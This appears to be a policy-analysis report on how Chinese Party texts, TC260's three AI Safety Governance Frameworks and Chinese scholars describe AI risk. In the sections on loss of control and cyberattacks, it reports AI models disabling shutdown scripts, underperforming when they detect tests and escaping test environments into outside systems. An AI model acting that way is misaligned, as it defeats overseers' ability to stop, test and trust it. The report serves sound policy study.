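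The warning ends a long paragraph on cross-border risks, after Qing discusses faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities during 2026, and military algorithms whose mistakes could escalate a war. "More alarming still", Qing writes, frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints (脱离人类约束的迹象). Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that there might even be major safety risks "that threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存).

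Qing presents only the first of these claims as fact and the others as possibilities. Qing doesn't say which models have shown the signs, but OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious candidate. The Straits Times reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around a British institute's test environment. In July, Zhong had blamed escape on American laxity. Qing blames no country for it, although the essay attacks unnamed countries over export controls and exclusive clubs.

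In English, an intelligence explosion usually means that AI improves itself, each version building a better one, until it far exceeds human intelligence. jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that some Chinese readers take Qing's term as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than rapid progress. Both readings include the threat to human survival, but the stronger one seems more likely, because Qing has already written that advanced agents show features of continual "self-evolution" (自我进化) and that traditional evaluations struggle to predict the limits of their abilities.

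According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the passage in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* is a journal of the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it for guidance on the correct line. However, jacquesthibs cautions that some may take the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

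The text partly supports that caution. Qing quotes Xi several times, but not on survival, and Xi's own formula that AI should stay under human control is much milder. The byline gives no post or institution and may well be a pen name. But the sentence was hardly a slip, since the website's editors repeated it word for word. The idea had also appeared in an earlier expert commentary on the CAC's website, which, according to the Straits Times, said that a principle in the 2025 Framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The *Qiushi* essay probably shows that Party writers are now allowed to discuss human extinction as a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that the leadership has adopted the idea.

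Qing's remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing recommends developing better tools for detecting risks, sharing them as open source, and building safety tests and emergency response into the whole AI process. Qing also asks countries to draw "safety red lines that no one may cross", without saying where the lines should be, and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The essay doesn't call for a slowdown. Qing would start international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. That may be realistic diplomacy, but those projects would do little to address the risk of a model with goals of its own.

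### More concrete, or only more alarmed

A text can become more concrete about dangers, about responses or about both. It can also raise the stakes without doing either:

| Text | Danger | Response | Change in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Unnamed | "Take risk prevention seriously" | Starting point |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | Unnamed | Oversight systems | Slightly more concrete |
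| Xi at the study session, April 2025 | Unnamed, but "never encountered before" | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | More concrete about responses |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches | Lifecycle management, plus registration and assessments | More concrete about both, within narrow limits |
| Work report, March 2026 | Effects on jobs | "Improving AI governance" | New subject, little detail |
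| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | AI outside human control | Much the same as in April 2025 | More alarmed |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Six categories, with named products | A system to prevent and control security risks | More concrete about dangers |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Threat to human survival | Undefined red lines, better tools, cooperation | Mainly more alarmed |

Proposed responses to AI risk became more concrete mostly between 2023 and March 2026, before China's leaders began to describe loss of control more urgently. When Xi and then *Qiushi* described a much larger danger, they proposed the same measures as before, namely monitoring, early warning and emergency response. None of these texts sets a capability level at which a developer must stop or report, or identifies the agency that would respond if a model escaped. Chen's essay describes dangers in the most detail, but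 it focuses mostly on what people might do with AI.

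## What changed between the three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework?

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published an edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. Each edition is in Chinese with an English translation. Comparing the three is a good way to see how the language of AI risk has changed, because they are the same kind of text from the same body.

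The drafters changed slightly between editions 2.0 and 3.0. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which includes a translation of the official notice, names the national computer emergency centre as the organiser of edition 2.0. For 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") names the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and a data and technology centre under the CAC. This may explain some differences in emphasis, but the shift is much smaller than the one from the science ministry's ethics committee to the CAC.

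TC260 attributed each update to changes in the technology. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface to 2.0 called recent advances "beyond expectation" and mentioned new reasoning models. In the preface to 3.0, the committee wrote that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

### Structure and classes of risk

The overall structure has stayed the same. Each edition sets out principles, sorts risks into classes, matches technical countermeasures to them, and then adds governance measures and safety guidelines.

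| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four | Adds one on preventing loss of control | Five |
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Adds derivative | The same three |
| Technical countermeasures | For both classes | More detailed | For all three classes |
| Governance measures | Ten | Include a system for assessing AI safety | Five groups, one of them on regulatory "sandboxes" |
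| Safety guidelines | Arranged by actor | Arranged by stage of the life cycle | Arranged by stage of the life cycle |
| Other parts | Table matching risks to measures | Risk grading, principles for trustworthy AI | Appendices on risk grading, agents and trustworthy AI |

*Inherent* risks (内生) come from faults in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment, such as when a chatbot invents a court case. *Application* risks (应用) arise when people misuse the technology or use it badly, such as when a fraudster uses AI to copy someone's voice. *Derivative* risks (衍生) are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, such as when law firms stop hiring junior staff because of AI.

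Geopolitechs says the first edition has all three classes of risk, but that edition lists only two. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* correctly treats the third class as new in 2025. The English version of 3.0 translates the same Chinese word for this class as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi Jinping made a distinction between "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks that closely resembles TC260's scheme.

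The number of risks grew slowly at first. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26, 13 of them inherent and 13 from applications. Version 2.0 has nearly thirty, according to Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists 17 inherent risks alone, up from 13 in v1.0.

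The first edition's guidelines already had 35 items. In them, TC260 asked developers to write test rules and produce detailed reports, and asked service providers to report safety incidents to the authorities. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the difference when it describes 1.0 as a "declaration" and 2.0 as an "instruction manual" with more than 30 measures in its guidelines.

In 2.0 the committee rearranged the guidelines by stage, from research and deployment to operation and use. SESEC thinks this leaves fewer gaps. The change may also make responsibility less clear because, unlike an instruction to "service providers", an instruction about the "operation" stage may not show who is at fault if it isn't followed. State media presented clearer responsibilities as one of the improvements in 3.0.

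The wording on three risks shows more of what changed:

| Risk | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" in the future | "Circuit breakers" for "extreme situations" | Models that have refused to shut down or hidden their abilities |
| Weapons | Fewer skills needed by "non-experts" | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" | A call for shared norms on catastrophic risks, with no weapon named |
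| Ethical and social harm | Challenges to the "traditional social order" | "Significant decline in demand for traditional labor" | Effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethical norms |

### Loss of control

In 2024 TC260 put loss of control last in a list of "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order. It wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. It listed two countermeasures for the ethical risks. One was to filter training data against discrimination. The other, the only one with much bearing on loss of control, was to equip AI in government, infrastructure and other sensitive areas with emergency controls.

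Other parts of TC260's first edition were more useful. The committee wanted emergency plans and drills, two years before Miao Wei called in *People's Daily* for regular drills. It told users in important sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. It also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached "a certain threshold". This is close to a rule for frontier AI, but the committee didn't say what the threshold was.

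The second edition has a separate principle on preventing loss of control, which is also the first subject in the new appendix on trustworthy AI. It calls for a "human control system" at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. The countermeasures include "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong. This is a clear advance on the first edition because an inspector could check whether a product has an off switch. But the term "extreme situations" sets no threshold, so a company would still have to decide when one had begun.

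The first edition already covered AI-made weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI. The second edition, 2.0, made both risks more prominent and gave a more practical answer to loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, and gave these two risks as examples. Hong's comment, which Sheehan and Singer quote, slightly overstates the change.

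In 2026 TC260 described loss of control as something that had begun to happen. Under inherent risks, in the part on model faults, it wrote that a model may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The point about outside resources clearly comes from the item on "acquiring external resources" in 1.0, but TC260 now lists it as a technical fault instead of an ethical risk.

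A box in the text gives three kinds of examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- Some models refused an order to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue their task.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment.
- Some used flaws in a test environment to break out and enter real outside systems, in order to raise their scores.

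The last example matches the break-in at Hugging Face that Zhong Yan had described on *Qiushi*'s website in July, though TC260 names no company. The committee adds that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests are valid. The doubt about tests is important because China's regulatory system relies heavily on testing, and a model that recognises a test can pass it without being safe.

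In the preface, TC260 goes further, writing that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can predict and control. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) highlights this warning. The summary printed with the column says that AI "may" show such a trend, but the Chinese text says it already does (已显现出).

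This came two months before *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, printed its essay on an "intelligence explosion", so the idea appeared in an expert document first. The preface doesn't say how to measure self-acceleration or what speed would justify a pause.

The experts also took some language from the leadership. In 3.0's principle on loss of control, TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai that July. The preface also repeats his wording about strengthening risk awareness and ensuring safety and controllability. These passages show political alignment more than new thinking. The box on shutdown and deception is better evidence of what the technical drafters had learned, because it describes behaviour that a tester could look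 for.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

TC260 described weapons risk fairly concretely from the start. In 2024 it warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It asked developers to keep sensitive information about such weapons out of training data, and called for better ways to trace how people use AI systems.

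The second edition explains more about how dangerous knowledge might spread. It mentions extremist groups and terrorists, and "retrieval-augmented generation", a method in which a model looks up documents before it answers. A model using this method could still find dangerous material that a developer had removed from its training data. "Loss of control" in this passage means that people lose control over who has the knowledge, not that AI escapes human direction.

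Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training takes in dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. But one of the countermeasures they quote, the "exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", appears in the same words in the first edition. The committee described a new way the danger could arise but kept an old countermeasure that doesn't prevent it. It is fairly easy to identify who would apply this countermeasure, since developers choose the training data, but it includes no test of whether the finished model can help someone make a weapon.

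For 3.0, the committee added a call to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). It is the first item of its kind in the general statement of principles, and broad enough to cover weapons as well as loss of control. But the committee called only for studying norms, not for following them, and the item doesn't define a catastrophe. The CAC seems to have had biology in mind at the time, since Concordia AI's newsletter reported four days before the release that the regulator had flagged risks from the combination of AI and biology.

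The change on cyber weapons is much clearer. The first edition put them in the same item as nuclear and biological weapons, and had a separate item on hackers who use AI to find flaws, crack passwords or write malicious code. The third edition has a whole section on AI's effect on cybersecurity. It covers attackers who can launch an attack just by describing it in ordinary language, and defenders whose tools rely on fixed rules and can't keep up.

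It also covers attacks that no person ordered. TC260 writes that an agent with a legitimate goal might cross a boundary, form an intention to attack and carry it out, and that a severe case could cause a large security incident without warning. A second box refers to tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environments. Chen Yixin's essay from the day before dealt mostly with human opponents, whereas TC260 treats the AI system itself as a possible attacker.

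### Ethical and social harm

The first edition's category of "ethical" risks covers discrimination, a widening "intelligence divide" between regions, and challenges to the traditional social order. The committee wrote only vaguely about employment, saying that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education".

The worry was easier to recognise in the second edition, from 2025, which says that AI reduces the value of labour and with it the demand for traditional work. Sheehan and Singer also found concerns that relying on AI could weaken independent learning and creativity, that easier access to biological information would create new ethical problems in research, and that people might become emotionally dependent on systems that imitate humans. SESEC also lists pressure on energy and other resources.

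The derivative class covered ethical and social harm at greater length and in more detail than before. The framework was weaker on how to respond to such harm. A cybersecurity committee can ask a developer to test for bias, but it has few tools for dealing with unemployment.

In 3.0, TC260 kept the derivative class and also included ethical concerns in its discussion of particular products. For example, the section on "embodied" AI (具身智能), meaning AI that acts through a body such as a robot or a vehicle, lists robots that people mistake for humans, machines that overstep bodily boundaries, emotional dependence and manipulation, and a lack of ethical rules for close contact between people and machines. TC260 treats missing ethical rules and unclear responsibility as causes of injury and psychological harm. This is much closer to a safety engineer's list of hazards than to the "people-centred"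 language of 2021.

The description of discrimination changed less, and in the other direction, becoming less specific. In 2024 the committee named ethnicity, religion, nationality and region as subjects of possible bias, and its countermeasure added gender, age, occupation and health. The corresponding risk in 3.0 refers only to unfair or discriminatory results.

The first edition, published in 2024, specified who should carry out some of its ethics measures, which it did not do for the risk of AI seizing control. Developers were to hold ethics reviews, consult experts and assess bias in their models. Service providers were to assess whether their products might harm users' mental or physical health. These measures set no limits on how much bias or harm was acceptable.

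### Open models and agents

Coverage of two other subjects grew a great deal, partly because Chinese companies were releasing more of both kinds of product. The first is open-source models, which anyone can download and change. The 2024 edition encouraged open source to secure the supply of technology, but warned that faults in a base model could pass to products built on it. The 2025 edition also warned that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

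Sheehan and Singer consider this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, the downloadable numbers that make up a trained model. They find the countermeasure unsatisfying because it consists only of stronger assessment of how faults spread. That wouldn't stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model.

In 3.0 the committee acknowledged that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It was just as critical of closed models, because their developers design the safety rules alone and outsiders cannot check them. Open models are a Chinese strength, so the drafters had reason to avoid presenting them as more dangerous. They did add some limits. According to the interviewer in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), a state television interview reprinted by 华侨网,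 3.0 specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models.

The second subject is agents. The section on them in 3.0 divides the danger into four parts:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands its task, or an outsider diverts it to a different goal.
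- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a service that the agent relies on, or feeds it false answers.
- **Memory.** The agent keeps information it shouldn't, or acts on memories that someone has corrupted.

Most of these are ordinary security problems. TC260 had already covered agents in a 90-page report. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report identified 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI took as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

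The longest appendix in 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents, at about nine pages in the Chinese text. The appendix on grading is about three pages long and the one on trustworthy AI about two. The whole class of derivative risks, including social and ethical harm, also takes up about two pages. Ethics therefore makes up a small share of the document, partly because the committee added so much about agents.

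### Grading an AI agent in a hospital

The first edition called for grading AI systems but didn't explain how. The second introduced three dimensions: the scenario in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It also set out five risk levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The third edition's principle on risk keeps the three dimensions and says that countermeasures should match the grade.

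Suppose a company sells 200 hospitals an agent that reads patients' records, orders blood tests and adjusts drug doses. A doctor reviews its decisions once a day.

The *scenario* raises the grade because a wrong dose can kill someone. The *level of intelligence* raises it too, since the agent plans several steps and acts before a doctor sees the result. *Scale* raises it further, because a fault in the shared model could produce the same wrong dose in 200 hospitals on the same morning, while a human doctor's misunderstanding affects only that doctor's patients. "Major", the fourth of the five levels, seems a reasonable grade. "Extremely serious" is probably better kept for failures that could threaten a region or country.

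If only one ward used the agent, the scale would be small but the other two dimensions would stay the same, so the grade might drop to "considerable". If the company limited the agent to drafting discharge letters for a doctor to correct and sign, the grade might be "moderate" or "low", even though the agent would still be used in a hospital. The grade depends at least as much on what the system may do without a person as on whether its use is medical.

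Another assessor could reach a different grade, because the rubric doesn't set a weight for each dimension. It is also unclear whether 200 hospitals is a large scale in a country the size of China. Sheehan and Singer found the rubric rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and they note that its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it. For this agent, health officials would need to set the weights and the thresholds for scale.

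The hospital would then use the list of agent risks to check whether the agent can open the records of patients it isn't treating, whether someone could tamper with its drug database, and whether it might confuse two patients in its memory. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, described three layers of checking in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on"). The company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator does further checks on a sample. Li's institution helped draft 3.0, so this account is good evidence of what the drafters intended.

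It is unclear whether those checks would work yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which also helped with the drafting, told the same programme that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. All three would matter for the hospital's agent.

### Mostly addition, with some conversion

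TC260 kept much of its general statement of principles from 1.0 in 3.0, even as it added procedures. Both editions give equal weight to development and security, make innovation the priority, and call for AI that is safe, reliable, fair and transparent. The preface to 3.0 also keeps the older language of putting people first and using AI for good.

The statement in version 1.0 (2024) included protecting national sovereignty and the rights of citizens and organisations, and the one in version 3.0 (2026) doesn't. But the first principle in 3.0 still mentions the public's rights and national security, and it adds risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). It puts the public's rights first and national security third, reversing their order in 1.0. This change in priorities gives little support to the idea that procedures have replaced values. TC260 also issued separate ethics guidelines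 in 2026, which suggests it hasn't abandoned the subject.

Addition therefore best describes the changes across the three editions. Some conversion also occurred, most clearly with loss of control, which began as a distant ethical risk and became a fault that testers could look for in a model. Ethics review was already a procedure in the first edition, so its conversion happened before the series began.

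The Framework is not binding, but companies would be unwise to ignore it, because TC260 may turn parts of it into standards. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called it a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic, because TC260 released 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and because the earlier edition had led to work on Chinese standards. Four months after 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

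## What have Chinese scholars and think tanks written about AI risk?

Chinese scholars began writing about AI ethics in large numbers around 2020, and from the start many wanted laws and institutions as well as principles. Two systematic studies have counted the dangers and remedies in their articles, one by hand and one with a language model.

### Two counts of the literature

Junhua Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, searched China's main academic database for "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020. The search returned 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020, so the review is mostly a snapshot of one year. Zhu discarded 66 as off topic and coded the remaining 262 by hand. These were the commonest concerns and remedies, ranked separately, with the number of times each came up:

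| Rank | Concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Privacy (99) | Structural reform (73) |
| 2 | Equality (95) | Legislation (69) |
| 3 | Human agency (88) | Defining values (64) |
| 4 | Responsibility (58) | Ethical principles (52) |
| 5 | Security (50) | Accountability (45) |

"Structural reform" includes ethics review committees, audits of algorithms and penalties for misuse. Scholars in 2020 therefore asked for institutions and laws more often than for principles, which doesn't fit the account that ethics came first and procedures later. They also considered distant risks, asking in the articles on human agency whether a general AI could be a moral agent and what would happen after a "singularity", when AI outgrows human understanding. Nearly half of the mentions of security concerned national security, such as hostile powers spreading deepfakes.

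Zhu also counted 41 criticisms of Google and 32 of Facebook, but only eight of ByteDance and five of Baidu. The articles contain little about state facial recognition or social credit, and seldom use the word "freedom", even when they describe people losing some of it. Zhu suspects that authors avoided domestic scandals or that journals filtered them out. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences, so the people who build AI were almost absent. Zhu's search missed articles that use "governance" instead of "ethics", which probably include many on risk management.

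Nan Jiang (2025) collected 1,442 articles from 2015 to 2024 for *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. Of these, 844 had authors at Chinese institutions and 598 had authors at institutions in the EU. Jiang used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify which of 29 topics each article discussed, then compared the share of articles on each topic before and after the start of 2020.

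In the later period, Chinese authors wrote more about privacy, fairness and transparency, though they used the term "human rights" less often. They also proposed technical solutions much more often, and social scientists joined in. These solutions seem to have added to the ethical proposals rather than replaced them, since ethical standards and responsible use were still the leading proposals over the whole decade in both China and the EU. Chinese authors gave more attention than Europeans to security, legislation and the danger of uncontrollable AI.

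These results call for considerable caution. Jiang reports that Chinese scientists increasingly discuss "severe harms", but the earlier period contains only 14 of their articles. The model also did worst on Chinese social science articles from 2020 to 2024, which make up 568 of the 844 articles. Jiang checked its answers against 78 hand-labelled articles using the F1 score, which penalises both missed topics and false alarms. The average for the social science group was 0.38, below the 0.65 Jiang set as the mark for good performance.

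Jiang's correction for these errors doesn't help much. It counts each "yes" as 1, multiplies it by the model's share of correct answers for that topic and group, and rounds the result at 0.5. Every "yes" therefore stays if the model was right 60% of the time, but becomes a "no" if it was right 40% of the time, which removes the topic from that group.

Both studies searched for articles on ethics, so neither can show whether such articles are becoming less common relative to articles on risk management. Studies that count words in policy documents are better suited to testing for the same shift in official texts.

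### Agile governance

Zhu's search may well have missed much of the writing on "agile governance". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominant governance framework in Chinese academia. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is its best-known advocate.

Xue explained the idea to Kuo in *Agile Governance*, a mid-2026 podcast interview. Regulators traditionally gather all the evidence, consult everyone and then issue a comprehensive rule, but by then AI has changed. Xue wants them to move fast, accept incomplete rules and stop treating companies as opponents.

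Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024) argue in *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies are inherently bad at handling uncertainty, so regulators should start by sorting AI into classes. A regulator classifies the risks of a particular AI industry based on how it develops and innovates, then chooses a combination of policy tools for that class.

Acting fast and correcting later works well only if the first mistake is survivable. A regulator can fix a bad rule on shopping algorithms the following year, but may not get a second chance with a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Xue seems to accept this. Asked by an interviewer for Pekingnology whether governance should prevent problems or respond to them early, he said it depends on the type of risk.

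In March 2026 Xue applied the approach to AI agents. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of a forum in Beijing, he cited an evaluation that found security problems in 36.8% of 3,984 "skills", or add-ons, for the open-source agent OpenClaw. He said governance should move "from content safety to behaviour safety" (从内容安全向行为安全), meaning from what a system says to what it does. His remedies included separating an agent's permissions, monitoring it throughout and making sure that people can intervene. Though a leading advocate of practical controls, he also kept the older ethical principle of putting people first and using AI for good.

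### One AI law or many small rules

Legal scholars disagree about whether China needs a general AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Two groups of scholars, one led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published or updated their own drafts in 2024. Both drafts grade AI by risk. Zhou's would require permits for AI on a "negative list" and lighter registration for the rest, while Zhang's would put extra duties on "critical AI", including the largest foundation models.

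Zhou has since argued in an academic journal that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, Concordia AI reports in *AI Safety in China #24* (2025). He proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk technologies, subject to strict triggers to prevent abuse. Unlike the Party texts on loss of control, his proposal identifies who would act and what they could do. Zhou didn't settle what the triggers should be, and he acknowledged that China's legal scholars have no consensus on the need for a general law.

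His opponents mostly want to keep regulating AI piece by piece. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) cites a scholar named Ding, who argues that rules should depend on the context in which people use AI. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) argues for "moving fast in small steps". Wayne Wei Wang (2025) takes a middle position, in which local experiments and sector-specific rules gradually lead to national standards.

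Even Zhang Linghan now praises the piecemeal approach. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) wrote that AI governance worldwide is moving from principles to practice, and that China stands out for responding quickly to concrete problems, not for having a single law. Zhang may have changed position or may be adjusting sensibly to what the legislature will pass. Either way, both sides want binding rules and disagree about their form.

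### Warnings of human extinction

Some Chinese researchers spoke of extinction years before *Qiushi* did. In 2023 Zeng Yi, an AI and AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI might replace humans and cause their extinction, in the short term as well as the long term. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the American institute MIRI, quotes both. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such quotations, but the statements are clear enough.

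Yao also signed *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which warns of large-scale social harm, malicious use and irreversible loss of control. Yao's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and, according to Tsinghua University's announcement (2024), Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. The paper cites two of Xue's articles on agile governance. In April 2026 Xue joined American and Chinese scholars at a public meeting on Capitol Hill to warn of existential risk, according to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). People can therefore favour light, flexible rules for most AI and still fear the most advanced systems.

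The Party wants AI to be "people-centred", but Zeng has called human-centred principles short-sighted, because future AI might become conscious or a moral agent. He prefers "symbiosis" between humans and AI, which he links to the Chinese philosophy of harmony. Zhu found the same split in academic journals, where some authors defended human-centredness and others argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism never required it.

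The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives good reason to doubt that these warnings are meant for foreigners. Most of the statements it collects are in Chinese and appeared on local platforms, many in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. This evidence does not show how many scientists agree with the warnings.

The most detailed recent statement from this group is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. Zeng led the work with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The document sorts risks into five areas: crime and misuse, false information, failures in critical systems, gradual social damage, and catastrophic or existential risks. The first three already cause substantial harm, while the conditions that could trigger the last remain poorly understood.

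Zeng and the other writers, however, set priorities by urgency and by how widespread and reversible the damage would be, rather than simply putting existential risk last. They say frequent but local harms need a fast response, and slow social changes need monitoring. For urgent dangers whose effects would be hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. They also want caution over any work that could lead to superintelligence until its safety is adequately established. But they set no numerical thresholds. The long list of contributors includes staff from Alibaba, Huawei and several state bodies, but the writers state that the text represents no institution's position, which limits what one can infer from the list.

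### AI as a matter of state security

Security scholars start from rivalry between states. In an article translated by CSIS, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong describe leadership in AI as a tool of American hegemony. As Arcesati and Creemers explain, Huang and Yao fear that generative AI will divide the world into "haves and have-nots", and that Western countries will use it to manipulate Chinese public opinion. They also mention leaks of government data, easier crime and mass unemployment. Part of their proposed response is to spread non-American AI through regional organisations, which China would set up to share models, training data and infrastructure with other countries.

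Other scholars have made the approach less one-sided. A Peking University article, *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), treats AI relations between countries as a problem of non-traditional security. It considers how large a risk is and how easily countries can identify it, as well as whether they compete or cooperate. Its cases range from nuclear weapons to the energy that AI computing uses.

In an essay summarised by Concordia AI, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that someone could remove a model's safety training and use the model to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. This danger doesn't depend on a hostile government, and it is much closer to the worries of Zeng and Yao than to those of Huang and Yao Haolong. The label "security scholar" is rather loose and doesn't predict very well which risks someone will take seriously.

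### Why CAICT ranks loss of control fairly low

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a report on AI safety governance on 24 November 2025. The report lists loss of control as a risk but gives it "medium-low" priority.

According to Concordia AI, CAICT ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives top priority to severe harms that current systems already make likely. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence would be extremely severe, but CAICT considers them unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, so it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

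ChinAI's partial translation is probably of the same report. The publisher, subject and year match, and the text cites events from September 2025. Its "unknown risks" include failures of "value alignment", similar to the "alignment resistance" in Concordia AI's summary. The match isn't certain, because the translator, Jeffrey Ding, doesn't mention the priority ranking in his commentary. The evidence for the ranking therefore comes from Concordia AI alone. Ding adds that the four authors have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry.

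CAICT's method is real risk management, but it favours familiar problems. Two of its three variables, likelihood and maturity, rank new dangers lower, however severe. Ranking risks by expected harm could reverse the order, since even a small chance of a disaster that kills millions may matter more than a certain leak of customer records. The World Internet Conference's scheme partly avoids this problem because its criteria include whether damage is reversible, though it also gives weight to harms that are already occurring.

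The ranking also came before the events of 2026. Ten months after it was published, TC260 described models that had resisted shutdown and broken out of test environments. If CAICT used the same method again, it would probably have to raise its estimate of likelihood, and perhaps of maturity.

### Who borrows from whom

The clearest difference between academic and official texts is that scholars are more willing to disagree and to follow an argument to an uncomfortable conclusion. Zhou proposes a power to stop AI development, and Zeng questions whether humans belong at the centre of ethics. Scholars also like to give their approaches theoretical names, as Xu does in *Experimentalist Governance*, but that article's goals of sustainable innovation, "controllable" risk and shared human well-being would fit easily into a State Council plan. Its keywords include both "people-centred" and "risk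 management mechanism".

Some articles follow official language even more closely. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian (2025) call their approach "smart regulation" and quote Xi Jinping in the opening paragraph. They promise to balance development with security and vitality with order, both standard official pairings. Zhang Shuhua heads an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and state research grants supported the work. Such articles are poor evidence of independent academic opinion, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

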